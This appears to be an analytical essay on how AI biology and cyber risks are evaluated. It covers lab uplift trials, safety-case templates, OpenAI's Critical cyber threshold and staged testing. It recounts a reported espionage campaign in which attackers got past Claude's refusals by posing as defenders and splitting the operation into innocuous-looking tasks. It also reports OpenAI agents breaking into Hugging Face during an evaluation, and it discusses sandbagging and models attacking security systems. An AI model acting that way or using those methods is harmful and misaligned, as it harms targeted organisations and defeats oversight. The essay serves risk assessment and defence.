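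A larger effect in the laboratory still wouldn't mean an equally large increase in harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller increase makes sense if other steps lie between laboratory work and an outbreak, and if some of the risk comes from people who don't need this help.

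### Written biology tests as step tests

Before the trial, most of the evidence came from written questions. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, recalls that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This is a step test of knowledge, because the test-taker is given the situation and the problem and has to make a judgement but not carry it out.

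o3 took the test alone, whereas the trial measured novices using AI, and novices may use it badly. However, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on written and computer-based tasks from eight sets of biology tests, and those with AI did better than those with only the internet, and even better than experts. Ten of the novices came from fields such as English and philosophy and answered written questions over two months. Another 47 had technical backgrounds, and most of them did one longer programming task each.

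Novices can get expert-level answers from AI, at least when someone gives them the question. Specialists write these questions in technical language, which a novice can pass straight to the model. In the laboratory nobody supplies the question, so a participant whose experiment has failed has to notice what went wrong and describe it before the AI can help. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the gap, along with novices' difficulty in recognising wrong answers.

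The contrast between the two studies therefore has at least two explanations, the missing physical work and the missing question. The studies also used different people and tasks, so we can't tell from them how much each explanation matters. The comparison still shows that written scores are a poor substitute for measuring what people achieve in a laboratory.

### Is hands-on skill the bottleneck?

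Many biosecurity researchers expected physical skill to be the hard part. This skill is usually called *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people acquire by practice and can't easily put into words. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill, including the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate procedures require, comes from hands-on mentorship and can't be learned by reading the whole internet. If that is right, an AI could answer every written question correctly and still not make novices more capable in the laboratory.

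Some of the trial's findings fit this view. Participants in both groups said YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, was more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Cell culture fits less well. Experts say it depends on practised technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the novices in the internet group learned to do it without a teacher, given eight weeks, free materials and unlimited attempts. Hong and colleagues describe this success rate as much higher than anticipated, though they had assumed 53% in their planning, almost exactly the observed rate.

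The most direct evidence on the dispute comes from cloning, where AI seemed to help least. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents an analysis of the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original paper counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested both right and wrong options, then used the wrong ones. The analysts recounted by what each person used in their last attempt.

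| Stage of the cloning task | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 of 77 | 60 of 77 |
| Had a workable plan | 56 of 60 (93%) | 29 of 60 (48%) |
| Succeeded in the laboratory | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

The rates in each column multiply to the same overall rate, 12 of 77, but the difficulty falls at different steps. On the original count, giving everyone who requested materials a workable plan would have added about one success, and perfect hands-on work would have added 44. On the recount, a workable plan for everyone would have added about 13 successes and perfect hands-on work 17, so planning and physical skill look about equally important.

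The 41% is an upper estimate because the 29 people with a workable plan were probably more capable than the others, who might have failed in the laboratory even with a correct plan. But the models often recommended the wrong materials, which caused some of the failures that looked like poor technique. A lack of tacit knowledge could also explain many failures, since more than half of the people with a workable plan still failed.

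Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that 2026 models no longer make the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written prompts much better. They suggest that future trials with more advanced models could find larger effects. That is plausible, and it makes the trial's estimates a poor guide to current models. Righetti notes that AI companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was still running. But the newer evidence only concerns the quality of the advice. Whether novices would now succeed more often depends on how much of the remaining difficulty comes from hands-on work, which a test of advice can't measure.

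A trial could separate the two explanations by giving every participant a correct plan and then randomly giving half of them AI help with the hands-on work. The plan would serve the same purpose as the hint that Shao and colleagues gave their agents. If AI then made no difference, its value would lie in planning. If most people in both groups failed, physical skill would be the bottleneck, at least within the time allowed.

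Righetti warns that trials like this one might underestimate what AI could do for a real attacker. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. Other developers may also make a model more useful by building tools around it. On the other hand, people who used AI more didn't do noticeably better at cell culture, though this is hard to interpret because those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

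### An espionage campaign with people at the decision points

In the laboratory trial, people did all the physical work and AI gave advice. In cyber attacks, these roles can be reversed. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

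| Phase | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the targets and persuaded Claude that the work was defensive testing |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the targets' systems | Gave general direction |
| Finding and exploiting weaknesses | Found weaknesses, wrote attacks and gained access | Reviewed the findings and approved exploitation |
| Credentials and lateral movement | Collected logins, tested them and moved between systems | Reviewed the logins and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
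| Data collection | Extracted the data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Documentation | Recorded the whole operation | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, the AI spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes. In another, the AI spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes.

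The share of the work that people do doesn't measure how much they contribute to an attack's success. Someone who spends two minutes approving an attack contributes nothing if they approve everything, but they could prevent the attack from failing by stopping the AI from acting on a mistake. Claude sometimes reported logins that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The approval points don't show that the AI was incapable of making those decisions, because a state espionage group may prefer to make them itself.

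The campaign also shows why a model's completion rate on a range can understate its usefulness to attackers. The attackers built software that divided the operation into small technical tasks, passed them to separate copies of Claude, tracked progress and decided when to move to the next phase. The software therefore handled much of the planning and record-keeping that makes a range harder than a set of step tests. An AI that loses track during a long attack could still be valuable to such a group if it does the separate tasks well. Splitting up the work also helped the group get past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, because each task looked legitimate by itself.

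For a group this capable, the main gain may have been in volume. Suppose a team could attack three organisations at a time by hand and 30 with AI, with the same chance of success against each. It would achieve ten times as many intrusions, but an uplift study that gave each participant one target would find no effect. Anthropic had no comparison group, so its account can't establish how much the AI added. It also doesn't report how many targets passed each phase, so readers can't estimate a success rate for any step.

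Outside experts questioned the account almost immediately. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports doubts about the 90% figure. In BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), some security researchers went further and called the report "made up" or overstated. The article quotes the security expert Kevin Beaumont, who thought existing defences would probably detect the publicly available tools the attackers had used. He also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders recognise an intruder.

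The missing traces are the more serious problem, because outsiders cannot check what happened without them. Anthropic is the only source for the division of labour, could see only the attackers' use of Claude, and has a commercial interest in how capable its models appear. Beaumont's point about familiar tools is weaker as an argument about autonomy. Anthropic also says that the group relied mostly on standard open-source tools, but an AI that uses them without much supervision still replaces a person's labour. The exact percentage matters less than which steps people still did. Even if the AI did only half of the work, testing it alone on a complete attack would miss what it contributed.

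In its September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic says that AI directly executed or orchestrated attacks in most of the operations it describes, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One Russian espionage group had a workflow that automatically rebuilt its tools when security products detected them. Anthropic caught these operations and chose to publish them, so they can't show how common such attacks are. But they suggest that some attackers now leave to AI most of the steps between choosing a target and reviewing the stolen data.

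## What each kind of result can support in a risk decision

A company has to decide whether to release a model before it can see what attackers do with it, so it must rely on test results. A result may help *rule out* a pathway by showing that the model can't complete the attack, or *rule in* the pathway by showing that it can. Many results do neither, and developers make mistakes when they treat one kind of result as the other.

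### Ruling out and ruling in

| Result | What it supports | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Failure at a step that every route needs | The agent can't complete the pathway alone | The testers missed a route or didn't draw out the agent's full ability |
| Success on every separate step | No tested step rules the pathway out | The agent may be unable to link the steps, or the tests may omit one |
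| Completion on a range | The agent can carry out that attack on that network | Other networks have different weaknesses and defences |
| Failure on a range | The agent didn't finish with that software and token budget | The cause could be a missing skill, poor planning, the software or the budget |

Failure at an unavoidable step rules out only an attack by the agent alone. In the data theft, a person who is good at lateral movement could do that step and leave the rest to the agent. To rule out an attack by a person and the agent together, the developer would also have to show that the people it is worried about can't do the step.

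Failures also depend on *elicitation*, the work testers do to draw out a model's full ability, for example with better instructions, tools, agent software or extra training. A quick test with little elicitation can show that a model is able to complete an attack pathway, but a failure in that test doesn't rule the pathway out, because clumsy agent software may be the reason the model failed.

A completed range run needs no justification of that kind, but applying its result to real networks does. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that an attacker using the Astra models would still face the developer's safeguards and monitoring, the need to get into the network, and any security team watching it. But Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh said Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. The success rate against real companies could therefore be higher or lower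 than on the range, depending on the company.

### The cyber inability safety case

Safety engineers write this kind of reasoning down as a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues drafted a safety case for cyber attacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). It makes an *inability argument*, which claims that the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. They chose this form because it was the simplest and best understood, and because developers were already relying on it, often implicitly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument as a list of capability "red lines" with evidence that the model doesn't cross them.

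The template breaks one broad claim into narrower ones until a test can settle them:

1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues leave this threshold in words, because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical one.
2. Attacks are either conventional or novel. Tests cover the conventional ones. For novel attacks, the developer monitors use of the model after release and has a plan for revising the safety case or taking the model offline.
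3. The developer lists conventional threats, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target, and tests at least the easiest. In the worked example, the model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure.
4. Proxy tasks stand in for that ability. The example uses two sets of CTFs, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them, with thresholds based on how people at each skill level perform.
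5. The model scores below the thresholds even after thorough elicitation.

If every link in the argument holds, low test scores support the claim of low risk. Two of the links, the choice of threats and the choice of proxy tasks, depend on which steps the developer decides to test.

The proxy tasks cover only two steps of an intrusion, but an inability argument needs only one necessary step that the model can't do. The argument fails if an attacker can skip that step. For example, an attacker who uses a publicly known flaw doesn't have to find one, so a model that fails the discovery tasks could still help greatly with exploitation. Goemans and colleagues call the tasks adequate if failure to exceed the threshold "in either task suite" means that the threat is of no concern. Anyone who takes this to mean that failing one suite is enough would clear that model, so it is safer to require failure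 on both.

Developers who test the easiest threats assume that a model that can't help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a harder one. This assumption works for a model whose skills are fairly even. But a model that is good at only one hard step, like AI A in the earlier example, can help a fairly skilled attacker far more than a beginner, so a developer who tested it only with beginners would miss most of its effect.

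Goemans and colleagues list several other *defeaters*, or ways their argument could fail. Commercial pressure might lead a developer to choose tasks its model does badly. Scores on separate tasks might not add up to real ability, because skills interact. A state's hackers might have private data on software flaws and train the model further than the evaluators could. The model might also *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform, though they thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of this. They suggest outside review of the tasks as a partial remedy for the first two, and cautious thresholds for the third.

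They also point out that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and they would like to see probabilities attached. Uncertainty adds up across claims, as it does across the steps of an attack, so a developer who is 90% confident in each of five claims may be only 50% confident that all of them hold. If one claim were false, the model might still be safe, but the argument would no longer show it.

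### How much of the argument survives in 2026

Developers can no longer use the evidence at the bottom of the template for the most capable models. AISI found that models could do expert-level cyber tasks by 2025, so a developer can hardly claim that a leading model in late 2026 scores below an apprentice. The developer therefore needs some other argument for releasing the model. A high score doesn't prove that every non-expert with such a model is now dangerous, since people may use it badly, as many novices did in the biology trial.

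Narrower claims of inability are still possible, but each needs evidence that the model tried that specific task and failed. For example, a developer might want to claim that its model can't get past a competent security team. AISI's ranges had no such team and so didn't test this, which means their results can't support the claim.

The inability argument matters most for open-weight models, because users can run them without the developer's safeguards. Goemans and colleagues note that a developer can't effectively take such a model offline once people have copied it, so its safety case needs more foresight. An inability argument that is sound for one open-weight model may soon not hold for the next. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects open-weight models to gain abilities like Astra's during 2027. He cited an AISI estimate that these models trail the leaders by four to six months,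 and advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

The template also has a weakness in timing. It supports a decision about release, whereas *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as a document that developers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. Models that are good at hacking can do harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An argument completed just before release would have come too late to prevent that.

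### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks, its Preparedness Framework, has a cyber threshold called Critical. A model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards both during development and before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- *The exploit condition.* Without human intervention, the model can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical, real-world systems and develop working attacks on them. Such attacks are called *zero-day exploits*, because the system's makers have had no days in which to fix the flaw.
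- *The end-to-end condition.* Given only a high-level goal, the model can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish.

The exploit condition covers one powerful step of the pathway that the end-to-end condition covers in full. Joining them with "or" makes sense because a model that meets only the exploit condition could still do great harm. A capable group could carry out the other steps itself, and one exploit for a widely used product may work against thousands of organisations.

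OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so. All the capability evidence in its post concerns finding flaws and writing exploits:

| Evidence | Result | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, a public benchmark of known flaws | 100% | The model can write exploits, but it didn't have to find the flaws |
| An internal set of 20 serious flaws in V8, a browser component, disclosed from June to August 2026 | Much higher success than GPT-5.6 Sol, plus two unknown flaws found along the way | The model is less likely to have seen the answers in training |
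| Expert-led assessment of a hardened browser | Commands run on the computer itself, outside the browser's protections | The model can find several flaws and combine them |
| Expert-led assessment of a hardened operating system | Full control, starting from an ordinary user account | The same, on a different kind of product |

OpenAI built the internal set because it was worried that the public benchmark's problems had appeared in Astra's training. The expert assessments are the strongest evidence, since they involved unknown flaws in hardened products. But they covered only one browser and one operating system, not "many" systems, and the term "expert-led" doesn't specify how much of the work the experts did. The post is therefore only partial evidence that the exploit condition was met.

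Whether a result counts as a step or a whole pathway depends on the harm the evaluator has in mind, so the evaluator needs to state that harm along with the result. The browser attack had to get past several protections in sequence, so someone studying browser security would call it a whole pathway. Someone studying theft from a company would consider it closer to one stage, because the attacker would still have to get an employee to open the malicious page, then find the data and take it out.

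OpenAI's post describes no attack on a whole organisation, so it offers little evidence for the end-to-end condition. The best public evidence came three months later, when the Astra models took over Zero Energy's hardened network given only an objective. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. They do support it, although the models began with more access than AISI intended, so the attacks weren't quite end-to-end.

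A model that could reliably take over small, poorly defended companies by familiar methods would meet neither condition for OpenAI's Critical level, because the targets wouldn't be hardened and the attacks wouldn't be novel. OpenAI has a lower level, High, which it first applied to a model in February 2026. Even a model just below Critical could do a lot of damage, since many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

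Once OpenAI had accepted that Astra could do these things, it had to argue for release on other grounds. Goemans and colleagues name two alternatives to arguing that a model can't do the harm, and OpenAI used both. They are *control* (safeguards would stop the harm) and *trustworthiness* (the model could do the harm but wouldn't). For control, OpenAI reported automated monitoring for misuse and tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For trustworthiness, it gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

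A safeguard adds a step to an attacker's pathway, and as with any other step, repeated attempts raise the chance of getting past it. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through and there were no other safeguards, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting at least one through in eight requests. OpenAI's other layers are partly meant to prevent this by detecting suspicious accounts and treating them more strictly. The refusal rate alone therefore can't measure how well the safeguards work together.

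### Why findings on hardened targets differ

In September, Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". In December, AISI reported that the same model had taken over a hardened network in every run it completed. A reader who saw only the headlines might think one report was wrong or the model had improved in between.

In the FrontierCyber part of Irregular's evaluation, Astra attacked real, current software and devices, whereas AISI's target was a simulated company network with some of the usual protections missing. An agent attacking a single product has to get past that product's defenses, but on a network it can look for the weakest machine, a careless setting or a combination of small faults that nobody noticed. Having many routes to try can make up for a low chance of success on each.

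The starting positions also differed. The router fault on Zero Energy let the models start past the outer defences, an advantage they wouldn't have against a product hardened against outsiders. AISI plans to test from both outside and inside the network, which should show how much this mattered.

Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened" or say whether it meant the challenges in its hardest group, Elite, none of which Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol solved. In one of its other examples, Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's *sandbox*, the barrier that keeps web content away from the rest of the computer. Had that one setting been left on, the attack would have needed a second exploit to get past it.

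OpenAI reports that Astra got through a browser's sandbox in OpenAI's own assessment. This result is harder to reconcile with Irregular's conclusion than AISI's is, because OpenAI's and Irregular's findings both concern real products. The browsers may have been different, or OpenAI's experts may have given the model more time or help. Neither organisation names the browser, and Irregular withholds technical details because some of the flaws may still be unfixed. If both accounts are accurate, either a hardened browser doesn't count as "fully hardened" in Irregular's sense, or Astra can beat such targets only in some conditions.

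When a risk decision depends on whether the model can do something at all, a genuine success outweighs a failure by other testers. Irregular's finding is still evidence that Astra doesn't do it reliably. A company concerned about its own network should give more weight to AISI's result, and a company that makes browsers or phones should give more to Irregular's and OpenAI's.

### Early warning or proof

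Step tests give better early warning because they show progress before any model can finish a range. Completion rates can change abruptly, as they did on Zero Energy between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so a developer who waited for a completed attack would have had no warning from that range. Developers also need time to build safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and held back its largest training run until 28 August while it secured the systems involved. It designated Astra Critical on evidence about a single stage, three months before AISI published a completed attack on a hardened network.

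The argument for waiting for whole-chain results is that step scores can cause alarm too soon. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, passed nearly all of Google's hardest bottleneck tests but none of its simulated whole attacks. Some officials also see the whole chain as the real danger. Ben Dewar-Powell, who is responsible for AISI's own security, said at an event in October 2025 that he was concerned about AI automating the entire kill chain, "not just bits and pieces", because campaigns that had taken weeks could then take hours. The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’* reported his remarks.

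Much of the harm from false alarms falls on defenders, who use the same abilities to find and fix flaws. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It warned that the extra checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks that don't appear to involve security. Repeated false alarms would also make people less likely to act on a real one.

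A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Let *q* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous model without restrictions, and *C* the cost of restricting a harmless one. If the restrictions would prevent the loss, restricting the model is better on average when:

q × L > (1 − q) × C, or q > C / (C + L)

If the loss is 20 times the cost, the developer should restrict the model once the probability passes about 5%, and a high score on step tests could easily be enough. If the loss is only twice the cost, the threshold is 33%, and it may be worth waiting for stronger evidence. Two people who agree on what a test result means can still disagree about what to do, because they put different values on *L* and *C*.

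The harm from restricting a model too little or too much depends on how the developer releases it. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can tighten or loosen restrictions as evidence arrives, which makes either mistake less harmful. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can't undo a mistaken release. Results from single-step tests should therefore carry more weight in a decision to publish weights than in a decision to offer the model as a monitored service.

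### A staged design

Evaluators don't have to choose between the two kinds of test. They can begin with cheap tests of many steps and save the expensive ones for models that do well:

1. Run a broad set of step tests on every important new version of a model. Look for large improvements and for steps that the model can now do for the first time.
2. Test the suspected bottlenecks on the pathways that matter, from prepared states, with many attempts and thorough elicitation. Add hints and controls to find out what is holding the model back.
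3. Run the model on whole attacks, from starting points both outside and inside the network, with and without defenders.

What the developer does between stages matters more than their order. If it restricts the model only when all three stages give a warning, it will often act too late or not at all. Suppose each stage independently detects 90% of dangerous models. Requiring all three warnings would miss 27% of them, while acting on any one would miss 0.1%. But if each stage also gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless models, acting on any one would restrict 27% of those. As a compromise, the developer could impose temporary restrictions after the step tests and review them when the later results come in.

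If the model repeatedly fails, after thorough elicitation, at a step that the attacker can't avoid or do for themselves, that is a better reason to lift the restrictions than a failure on a range, which is the result with the least certain cause. The compromise makes it tempting, though, to lift them as soon as the model fails on a range.

The stages share some weaknesses, so three reassuring results may give little more assurance than one. A model could sandbag at every stage, and poor agent software could limit its performance throughout. If the evaluators have overlooked a route, neither their step tests nor their bottleneck tests will cover it, though a range without a planted route might reveal it. Shao and colleagues found that bottlenecks change from one model to the next, so evaluators who rely on a list drawn up for last year's model could test the wrong steps in the second stage.

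Testing a model before launch can take only a few days if the range already exists. According to Constantin, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched the model. But ranges take so long to build that evaluators have to start on the next one well before they know which model they will test on it, and they may misjudge how hard to make it. AISI misjudged the difficulty of Zero Energy, and completion rates on it now can't distinguish between the two models that solved it.

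Full runs also carry risks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cyber evaluation, and in August 2026 AISI published an incident report on an exercise in which seven models made 122 range runs. AISI ran its Zero Energy tests with no internet connection. The more capable a model is in step tests, the more secure the range has to be before the model attempts a whole attack there.

The three stages also don't measure how much a model helps people. AISI didn't test this kind of help on Zero Energy, and a model that gets stuck on every range might still help a skilled group with the one step they can't do themselves. Evaluators would need to add an uplift study, which may take so long that newer models appear before it ends, as happened with the biology trial.
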